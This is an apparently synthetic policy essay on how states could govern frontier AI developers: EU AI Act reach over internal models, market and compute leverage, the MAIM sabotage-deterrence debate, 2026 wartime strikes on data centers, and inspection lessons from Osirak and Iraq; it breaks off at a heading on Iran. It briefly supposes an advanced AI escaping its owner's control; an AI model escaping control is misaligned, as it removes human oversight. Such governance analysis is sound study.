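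The European Commission's guidelines cover a developer's internal use of a model if that use is essential for a product or service sold to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the Commission's guidelines hardly explain a developer's duties before a model reaches the market.

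If a developer trains a model in Texas and never releases it, whether the Act applies depends on what the developer does with the model.

| Use of the model | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Staff in a European office use it to write code | There is a good argument that it does |
| Staff in Texas use it to make training data for a model sold in Europe | Perhaps, if this use is essential for the product |
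| Staff in Texas use it to build a successor that also stays internal | Probably not |

Mills mentions the idea that companies could keep their strongest models internal but offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. If Europeans could buy those products, the Act might well apply. A company that used its models only to build better ones would be much harder to regulate, and that use most worries people who fear an intelligence explosion.

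The EU still has some influence over a company that keeps its best model internal but sells others in Europe. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must describe how they plan to improve a model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. These descriptions could reveal something about models the developer never sells. EU lawmakers could go further and make every sale conditional on disclosing internal models, but the Commission would have trouble finding out about a model the developer didn't disclose.

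Host governments can regulate internal use more directly. Pistillo notes that a California law, SB 53, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. California doesn't need to show that anyone has sold the model there.

### A developer that would rather leave

Supporters of market regulation argue that the EU can set global standards. A company that wants European customers may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. The argument is strongest for rules that affect training, since a developer is unlikely to train a frontier model twice. It is weaker for rules about release, because a company can easily delay a model or switch off a feature in Europe alone.

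Most large developers have cooperated, at least formally. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed at all, though the Act still binds it. Signatures are limited evidence that European law changes conduct, since a company may sign because it already does most of what the Code requires.

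A developer's European revenue limits how much the EU can demand. Suppose a company has €40 billion in annual revenue, €8 billion of it from the EU, and a new EU rule would force it to change its models worldwide. If only revenue matters, the company will comply as long as the rule costs it less than the €8 billion it would lose by leaving, or 20% of its worldwide revenue. If it could instead keep half its EU sales by offering an older model that meets the rule, refusing to change its newest model would cost only €4 billion, and the limit would fall to 10%. A company that expected its next model to be worth far more than its present sales might refuse to comply even with a rule that cost it little now, if the rule delayed that model.

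There seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer leaving the European market because of the Act, so nobody knows how close any of them is to leaving. The public might not notice a partial withdrawal. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to comment when journalists asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU.

A developer's host state may also retaliate on its behalf. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Soares reports that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new AI powers anyway, arguing that the rules would lose credibility without penalties. Besides imposing tariffs, the US government can restrict access to AI models, as its export controls did with two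 of Anthropic's models in June 2026. American companies also run many of Europe's data centers. European businesses that depend on American models and data centers could lose more from a confrontation than the developer would.

The EU has already postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay did not cover the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare points out. Still, it gives a developer that dislikes a European deadline some reason to wait and lobby.

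### States with little computing power

Most countries have neither a market like the EU's nor large data centers. Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the places where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered computing services in October 2023. They found 187 of these "cloud regions" in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions offered AI chips. China and the United States had 49 of the 101. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the best chip for training, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The census is old and counts locations rather than chips, but the experts the researchers interviewed thought counting chips would show an even larger American lead.

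Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those whose chips are better suited to running finished models the "Compute South". They call countries with no public cloud AI chips "Compute Deserts". A government in the Compute South can set rules for how local data centers run AI models, but it has little say over how developers train them. Building more data centers doesn't necessarily give it full control, because foreign operators also answer to their own governments.

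Small markets gain leverage by acting together. If a country provides 2% of a developer's revenue, the developer will leave rather than accept a rule that costs it 3%. Ten such countries with a common rule could impose costs of up to 20%, as much as the EU in the earlier example. But each member would be tempted to exempt the developer from the rule to attract its business, and the United States could pressure the members one at a time.

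Offering chips to members is another way to hold a coalition together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which would tie chip imports to international certification, much like the scheme by Trager and colleagues. The paper finds that the agreement could be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies.

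The agreement would most influence countries that want to host frontier AI and need to import the chips. That would help keep development in a few places, but it would do little to restrain the United States, which already has most of the leading sites and designs the chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could in principle refuse to supply American data centers with machines, chips or parts, but they would risk losing American technology that their own industries need and, in some cases, American military protection.

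Smaller states could also contribute evidence. Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia belong to an international network of government institutes that test AI models. These states can't recall an American model, but they could share test results with the European Commission, which can order changes to models sold in the EU and has only 36 evaluators.

A small country that hosts a foreign developer's data centers has more direct leverage. Malaysia, for example, could attach safety conditions to the large sites in Johor that Chinese companies rent. If it acted alone, the tenants might rent their next site in Indonesia or Thailand instead, so Malaysia would need its neighbors to adopt similar conditions.

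## Threatening to disable the data centers

A developer that keeps its best model to itself can avoid most conditions on sales, but it still trains the model in a data center that another state could attack. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. David Abecassis recalls the proposal in *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argued for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers threaten each other's AI projects without a moratorium agreement.

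### A prediction and a recommendation

MAIM is partly a prediction about how frightened governments will behave. A state that alone controlled a superintelligent system might soon invent weapons its rivals couldn't counter, and perhaps a way to defeat their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger too. The rivals would therefore have good reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would hesitate to begin.

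MAIM is also a recommendation for making that standoff less dangerous. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes that rivals discuss which projects they would find intolerable, respond to those projects in steps from mild to severe, and let each other verify what they are doing. It also recommends that they avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt both expect MAIM to become the default and urge the United States to prepare for it now.

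Either the prediction or the advice could be right without the other. Governments might sabotage AI projects without any of the recommended restraint, or they might all be unwilling to follow the plan even if it is sensible.

### Delaney's three premises

Delaney reduces the prediction to three premises and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and China threatens it, but the roles could be reversed. Russia might have even more reason than China to attack, because it has little chance of competing in AI.

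The argument depends on China expecting that it would lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Delaney gives this a 70% chance. An intelligence explosion could turn a small American lead into an enormous one, probably slowly enough for Chinese intelligence to notice. But even a very advanced system might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be a powerful deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China might stay close behind or steal the leading model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI does the research.

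Whether China acts depends more on what it believes about the danger than on the danger itself. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. If they remain skeptical, China might not act even if the danger were real.

China must also be willing to act, and Delaney estimates a 60% chance of attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. China would have little reason to trust an American promise to leave it alone, since nothing could enforce the promise afterwards. But it might fear retaliation or hope to catch up. It would also have trouble choosing when to attack, because the United States could build larger data centers and train larger models without ever taking one obviously dangerous step. Delaney replies that a vague limit can still deter. For example, Russia doesn't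 know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably send more aircraft if it knew that none would be shot down.

Finally, the United States has to back down, which Delaney also considers 60% likely. Most Americans would presumably rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate China, and China might offer to limit its own AI in return. But an American president might think China was bluffing, or fear looking weak. American developers might also keep going at better-protected sites.

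### What the 25% measures

Delaney multiplies the three estimates:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252

He concludes that these dynamics have about a 25% chance of slowing AI development by at least six months. But his definition of Chinese action already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is the product of his first two estimates, 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that China both causes this delay and makes the United States back down.

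The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for a deterrent, in which nobody has to attack. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race because it expects sabotage, but he counts that case against MAIM because no attack has caused a delay. Suppose that, if China fears losing its power, the threat alone has a 20% chance of deterring the United States, and that Delaney's other estimates apply to the remaining 80%.

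| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.6 | 42% |
| Attacks cause the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| The United States backs down, with or without an attack | 0.7 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6) | 34% |

Delaney describes the premises as largely independent, but multiplying the estimates doesn't require independence, because each one already assumes that the earlier premises hold. The connection between premises matters when one estimate changes, because others may change with it. If the United States committed itself to severe retaliation, the chance of its backing down might fall from 60% to 30%. Changing only that estimate would lower the overall probability from 25% to about 13%. But China would also be less willing to attack a country that it expected to retaliate, and if the estimate for China's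 willingness fell to 40%, the overall probability would be about 8%.

Delaney separately considers whether MAIM would be desirable, comparing a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown and an American race that China does nothing to stop. Someone who thinks AI can't be made safe without a long pause might accept some risk of conflict to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear winter might not.

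### The nuclear comparison

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could still destroy the other after being struck first. Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that make MAD work, including an unmistakable red line (the act that triggers a response), a visible attack, a known attacker and retaliation that is almost certain to succeed. AI development has no comparable red line and may be hard to see, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work. An advanced AI system, unlike a nuclear weapon, might also escape its owner's control.

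A model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why retaliation matters so much. In the nuclear case, a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons with probability π. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D, and it pays an up-front cost I in either case. Striking is worthwhile only if the gain from success is more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With a cost of 10 and damage of 1,000, an attacker needs a gain of only about 122 if its chance of success is 90%, but 9,100 if the chance is 10%. Well-protected nuclear weapons keep the chance of success low, so neither side has much reason to strike. In the model's AI race, waiting is no longer safe because the loser can't retaliate and also suffers the full damage if the winner loses control of its system. This result assumes that the winner dominates completely, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt.

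Hendrycks and Khoja say such comparisons miss the point because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation. A rival disables a project because it is threatening, even if nobody has attacked, and fear of sabotage can deter a developer that would never learn who was responsible. That answers the objections about attribution and surviving a first strike. But it makes the objection about visibility more serious, since a state has to find out about a project in time to stop it, whereas retaliation can wait until after an attack.

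In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions that he draws from research on deterrence. The table gives his main reason for doubt about each.

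| Condition | Applied to MAIM |
|---|---|
| The target can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | A model built for ordinary programming may also become good at AI research |
| The outsider can monitor the line | Even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do |
| The outsider can explain the line clearly | AI takes over research gradually, with no obvious point at which to object |
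| The target believes the outsider is able to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project, not end it |
| The target believes the outsider is willing to act | An open attack could start a war |
| The threatened harm outweighs the gain | A delay is a small penalty if the prize is world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Fear could make leaders cautious, or make them gamble |

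Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He thinks such an effort would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. Abecassis objects that the effort might move too fast for that, and that a line so close to the danger leaves almost no room for error. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the process taking months to years. But an outsider can seldom tell from a distance whether a busy site is doing research or serving customers.

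Inspection would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of attack to obtain it. Abecassis finds this circular. The outsider threatens to attack if the target crosses the line, but it can't tell whether that has happened without the inspections the threat is supposed to secure.

Abecassis thinks the outsider can escape this problem only by threatening something broader, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. It could then treat the refusal of inspectors as the offense, which is easy to observe. But it would be threatening to attack things it can't show to be dangerous, which Abecassis compares to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting deterrence with ordinary espionage and deliberately vague limits, then adding inspection later. Early threats would depend less on inspection if spies could learn enough to make them believable.

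Abecassis would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in data centers, which outsiders can see far more easily than automated research. But this rule would also prevent a lot of useful AI. It might be harder to enforce by threats, because few governments would risk a war over a data center that is still years from producing anything dangerous. Since very large data centers already exist, outsiders would also have to compel developers to give some of them up.

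### What a developer keeps by complying

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, published an early critique of MAIM in 2025. Among other objections, they argue in a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja that a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

The force of this objection depends on what the outsider demands. Suppose a country's ordinary AI industry is worth 40 to it and superintelligence would add 60. If the outsider demands an end to all frontier AI, complying leaves the country with nothing, so it does better to defy the demand if there is any chance the sabotage will fail. If the outsider objects only to fully automated research, the country keeps the 40 by complying. Defying has an expected value of 100 multiplied by the chance that sabotage fails, so the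 country should comply if it thinks sabotage has more than a 60% chance of destroying everything. If superintelligence would add 960 instead of 60, that threshold rises to 96%.

Threats also have to deter both sides at once. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how supporters of racing see the race, then argues against them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at a very wide range of tasks.) In the supporters' view, two countries that both hold back score 3 each, and two that race score 2 each. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Racing is therefore better for each country whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

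Now suppose sabotage imposes a loss on any country that races. If the loss is more than 1, racing alone is worth less than the 3 from mutual restraint. But unless the loss is more than 2, a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. A loss between 1 and 2 therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, and each country still needs evidence that the other is holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the need for that evidence doesn't depend on them.

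Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could be useful even against a country determined to race, because the country would have to spend money protecting its sites and might choose less provocative methods. This is plausible, but it would slow a developer rather than stop it. Abecassis has seen a similar result in war games, where the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

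Mazarr's larger worry is that each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a war, a situation he and his colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right if governments would attack anyway, but MAIM adds to the danger if it makes governments readier to attack.

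### The Gulf in March 2026

In 2026, states attacked data centers in two wars that had nothing to do with governing AI. On March 1, soon after American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran began, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Help Net Security attributes damage at a third, in Bahrain, to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon said in September that it could not restore data and resources held only at two of the three damaged facilities. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

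Iran also made threats. In March its Revolutionary Guards declared sites in the Middle East linked to 18 American technology companies to be lawful targets, as 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) reports. In April its armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project to build one of the largest AI sites outside the United States. Iran had not attacked the site by June.

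Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that, in response, the Emirates will probably replace a planned five-gigawatt campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first part, with a network of sites around the country. Officials are considering adding air defenses and putting some facilities underground. Construction of the first gigawatt is expected to continue with extra protection. These details come from anonymous sources, and G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is going as planned.

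### Russia in October 2026

Ukraine's attacks did more damage to AI hardware. Between October 8 and 11, its drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Infobae's *Ucrania golpeó tres centros de datos de Yandex y desató apagones digitales* (2026) reports that one of these sites housed two of the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI, and another housed the third. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* (2026) lists two more attacks that month, one on a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, and one on a data center that serves the social network VKontakte.

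Yandex had practiced for losing one data center, but not three in four days, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). More than 80 of its cloud services had problems, according to UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026). Yandex moved work to other Russian sites and restored most of the important cloud services within days. *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026) reports that all its services were running again by October 30, though some still lacked features.

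The hardware will take longer to replace. A source quoted in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) expects deliveries to take up to six months. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations says Russia can't easily replace. Yandex has not disclosed how badly the attacks damaged the supercomputers. If it lost them, export controls would prolong the loss, so an attack achieves more for an outsider that can also restrict the supply of chips.

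The Russian internet activist Mikhail Klimarev told reporters that the attacks had set Russia far behind in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations, however, says Russia was already years behind the United States and China, so it expects the attacks to set Russia back further but have almost no effect on the global race.

### Wartime attacks as evidence about MAIM

Neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to make a developer work more safely or stop a training run. Iran was retaliating for airstrikes. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the Yandex attacks as a reply in kind to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. According to Vesti.bg's *Украински дронове парализираха „руския Google“* (2026), Ukraine said it wanted to hit companies whose revenue supports the war and to make Russia spend resources on repairs.

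The attacks are therefore good evidence that a state can damage data centers without having anyone on site, but weak evidence about the rest of the theory. Nobody had to detect a forbidden project or decide whether it had gone too far. Neither attacker offered to spare a site if its owner changed how it developed AI. The attackers were also already at war, so they did not have to decide whether stopping an AI project was worth starting a war.

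In these recoveries, services moved within days or weeks because other data centers had room for them, while specialized chips were much harder to replace. A leading American developer would have more places to move its work than Yandex did, if it could rent or take over computing power from other users, so an outsider would have to disable many sites to stop it. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could do this to the other without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that it could be done, because frontier development needs such large and expensive sites.

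### Protecting the sites

Data center owners on both sides of these wars are now spreading out their computing. Yandex says it is moving to a more distributed system, and other Russian operators are buying protection against drones. Ukraine had already stored important government data abroad, which limited the harm from Russian attacks. Yandex could not do the same because Russian law requires companies to keep data in the country.

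The changes in the Gulf and Russia pose a problem for MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily. The Emirati plans suggest that some owners will at least try, though planning a few protected buildings is much easier than burying five gigawatts of data centers. If a country protects its sites because of an ordinary war, a rival might also think that country is preparing for an AI race.

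Other strategists want data centers to be better protected. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they disperse and defend their data centers so that an attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would leave no single moment when a rival had to strike or lose everything. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, partly because it would avoid disrupting American progress.

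If Mazarr is right that AI progress is gradual, protecting data centers from attack would make war over AI less likely. It would also remove one of the few ways a rival could stop a leading developer by force. Smaller, better-hidden sites are also harder for outsiders to monitor, so this protection could weaken agreements that rely on counting data centers.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

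American analysts have started to discuss these choices openly. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommends that the US government rehearse a crisis over a Chinese AGI project to work out when and how it might intervene. In passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes says cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option. These passages are more cautious than the article itself, which makes his recommendation sound like a call for airstrikes. Stokes also recommends talks with China and doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance.

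Even a cyberattack could lead to a much larger conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American position to show that a vague threat can deter, since no rival has tested where the limit is. Both points are fair, but together they create a problem for MAIM, because if American threats deter cyberattacks on important infrastructure, they may also deter China from attacking American AI.

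The risk of nuclear war that an attack could justify depends heavily on its chance of success. As a rough illustration, suppose Chinese leaders rate American domination as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 300, and believe that domination is 70% likely if they do nothing. An attack with a 50% chance of preventing it would reduce their expected loss from domination by 35. They should attack only if doing so adds less than about 12 percentage points (35/300) to the risk of nuclear war. If the attack has only a 20% chance of working, the limit falls below 5 points. An attack that only delayed the American project would justify even less risk.

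Supporters of MAIM expect mild attacks to come first, giving both governments time to negotiate. That could work if each side understands what the other means. But a small attack may fail or go unnoticed, and the target may see a larger one as the start of a war. AI infrastructure also supports ordinary military and economic activity, so an attack meant to stop one project could look like a broader attack.

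Ukraine's attacks did not lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, but this offers little reassurance about a crisis between the United States and China. Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, and data centers were one of many kinds of target. A similar attack in peacetime could start a war between the United States and China. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

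### Civilians and the law of war

Most large data centers serve many people who have nothing to do with AI development. After the attacks on Yandex, Russians had trouble paying for things, ordering taxis and reaching their personal data, and some courts postponed hearings. The disruption spread to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. Nine people were injured near one of the sites, though officials did not directly link the injuries to the data center. In Ukraine, a Russian attack on September 23 left about 100,000 homes in the Kyiv region without fixed internet.

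Delaney suggests that countries that prefer MAIM to an unrestricted race could build AI data centers in remote places, away from other important infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. This would be easier for data centers used for training than for those running services that need to be near their users. It would also require a government to make its own most valuable sites safer to attack, which few voters would welcome.

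International law has separate rules for when states may use force and how they may fight. The UN Charter prohibits force between states except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Many governments also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen. Training a model is not an armed attack, and any attack the model made possible might be months or years away.

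The RAND critics called threats to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the critics mistake self-defense for aggression. They argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and that sabotage could be a proportionate response. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. Current law gives their argument little support, and a rule that let states attack any research they considered a threat to their survival would be easy to abuse.

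During a war, armed forces may attack only military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. The expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with that advantage. A data center that an army uses can be a military objective even if civilians use it too. The case is weaker if the data center only earns its owner money that helps pay for the war. The US military counts some industries that sustain a war effort as legitimate targets, but many lawyers reject that view.

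Instead of claiming self-defense, a coalition could ask the Security Council to authorize force against a developer that broke an agreed limit. The United States and China can each veto such a resolution, so the Council could not authorize an attack on either country's data centers without that country's consent.

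## What being on site adds

Ukraine could damage Yandex's data centers without knowing what Yandex was training in them, but an outsider that wants a developer to keep to a rule has to find out whether it does. Satellites, customs records and spies often can't show this, but people inside the building might. Nuclear programs offer the best evidence of how much on-site inspectors add, because inspectors have worked in them for decades and bombing has forced them to leave more than once.

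### Four degrees of presence

An outsider can have nobody at a site, leave devices there, send visitors or keep staff there permanently.

| Presence | What it can establish about a training run | What it costs the host |
|---|---|---|
| None | That the site exists and roughly how large a run it could do | Almost nothing |
| Devices left behind | How much the monitored chips computed, and perhaps whether they were training | Some operating data, and foreign equipment in its buildings |
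| Visits | How many chips are there that day and, with access to records, what they did earlier | Secrecy during the visit, and the right to keep foreigners out |
| Resident staff | What is running now and, if they can question researchers, what the model is for | Lasting secrecy, and some control over its own territory |

Monitoring devices work between inspectors' visits, but the host can unplug them. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and monitors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had installed under the 2015 nuclear agreement. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record that connects today's count with earlier ones, for Iran's uranium-enriching centrifuges and can't restore it. After a gap, inspectors can count the centrifuges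 they find but can't tell what has been removed. They would have the same problem with chips if a host switched off the meters for a year.

A cluster of 100,000 H100s takes 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who came unannounced at random times, four times a year on average, would have a 27% chance of arriving during the run. For a 90% chance, they would need to come about 29 times a year, or about 140 times at a larger site that finishes the run in six days. Stationing inspectors at the site permanently would be simpler than visiting that often.

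Records can make up for some of this. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could repeat a sample of a developer's declared jobs to check that the chips did what was logged. Suppose a site with 471,000 H100-equivalents devotes six days of a 90-day quarter to a forbidden run and logs it as ordinary work. The log is then false for about 7% of the computation. If the logged jobs are of equal size, an inspector who repeats 43 random ones has a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. But the inspector needs the developer's code and data, and a data center that both sides trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

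Resident staff don't necessarily see everything. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gates, but they had no right to go inside. They stayed until 2009 under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Under its successor, New START, up to 18 short-notice inspections a year replaced the resident inspectors. Those inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Guards at a data center's gate could likewise count the chips going in and out without learning the developer's secrets, but they couldn't stop model weights from leaving over a network cable.

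Outsiders may learn more about AI at a developer's offices than at its data centers. Data center staff replace failed parts and maintain the cooling, while the researchers who know what a model is for usually work elsewhere. Inspectors at a data center in Indiana might therefore learn less than a single evaluator at an office in San Francisco.

### Osirak before and after the strike

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Reiter argues in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that the people already at the site would probably have stopped Iraq from using the reactor to build a bomb. Even so, people often cite the raid as proof that force can stop a nuclear program.

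French technicians were on site continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used more fuel than research did, and France supplied the fuel. The technicians made detection likely and France could have punished a violation by stopping fuel deliveries, but each would have been much less effective without the other.

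The CIA expected the reactor to make about 1 kg of plutonium a year, and Israel expected about 8. Even a sophisticated bomb would need around 5 kg, which would take five years to make on the CIA's estimate and less than eight months on Israel's. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued that Iraq could shut inspectors out, as it had for several months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout that closure, with access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it. This is good evidence that resident staff can cover a gap in visits. But Iraq's agreement with France guaranteed the technicians' access only until 1989, and because the reactor never ran, nobody knows whether France would have cut off a paying customer.

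After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a secret program. By Reiter's account, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and "learn how to deceive" the inspectors. The inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere.

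Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, gives the raid slightly more credit because it forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but says it also set off a covert weapons program that hadn't existed before. Reiter says Iraq began to consider nuclear weapons as early as 1971, bought the French reactor as part of that effort, and by December 1979 had a direct order from Saddam to build a bomb. He therefore blames the raid for expanding the program and driving it into hiding rather than for creating it. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991, while Reiter stresses the bomb-design problems it hadn't solved. Both say most of the effort took place where inspectors weren't looking. International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that an attack can give other countries a false sense of security.

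People on both sides of the argument rely heavily on Osirak, but it is only one case. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks did worse, often because the attacker missed or didn't know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb, when the legal case for attacking was weakest. An outsider considering an attack on an AI project would face the same problem, since the best time to strike is before anyone can show that the project is dangerous.

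### Iraq under sanctions and inspection

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and kept sanctions in place to make it comply. The size of the nuclear program surprised the inspectors, as The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* recalls. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away. In September they held a team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the team had found documents about the weapons program. Sanctions and the threat of more bombing kept the inspectors in the country, and this outside pressure worked in those years largely because the inspectors found out what the Security Council should demand next.

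Iraq hid a biological weapons program until 1995, even with inspectors in the country and cameras at many sites. It admitted producing biological agents only after inspectors had used suppliers' records to trace imports of many tons of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. An inspector who counts fewer racks than a company bought could likewise use chip export records to question the company about the rest.

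The inspection arrangement in Iraq failed partly because Iraq had no assurance that complying would end the sanctions. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations, which gave Iraq less to gain from cooperating. In December 1998 the inspectors left just before American and British bombing began, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

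Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. By March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program, contradicting the American government's claims. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later concluded that the program had ended in 1991. A few months of visits had produced a more accurate answer than years of intelligence gathered from outside. The invasion also showed other governments that admitting inspectors might not prevent an attack.

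### Iran before and after June 2025

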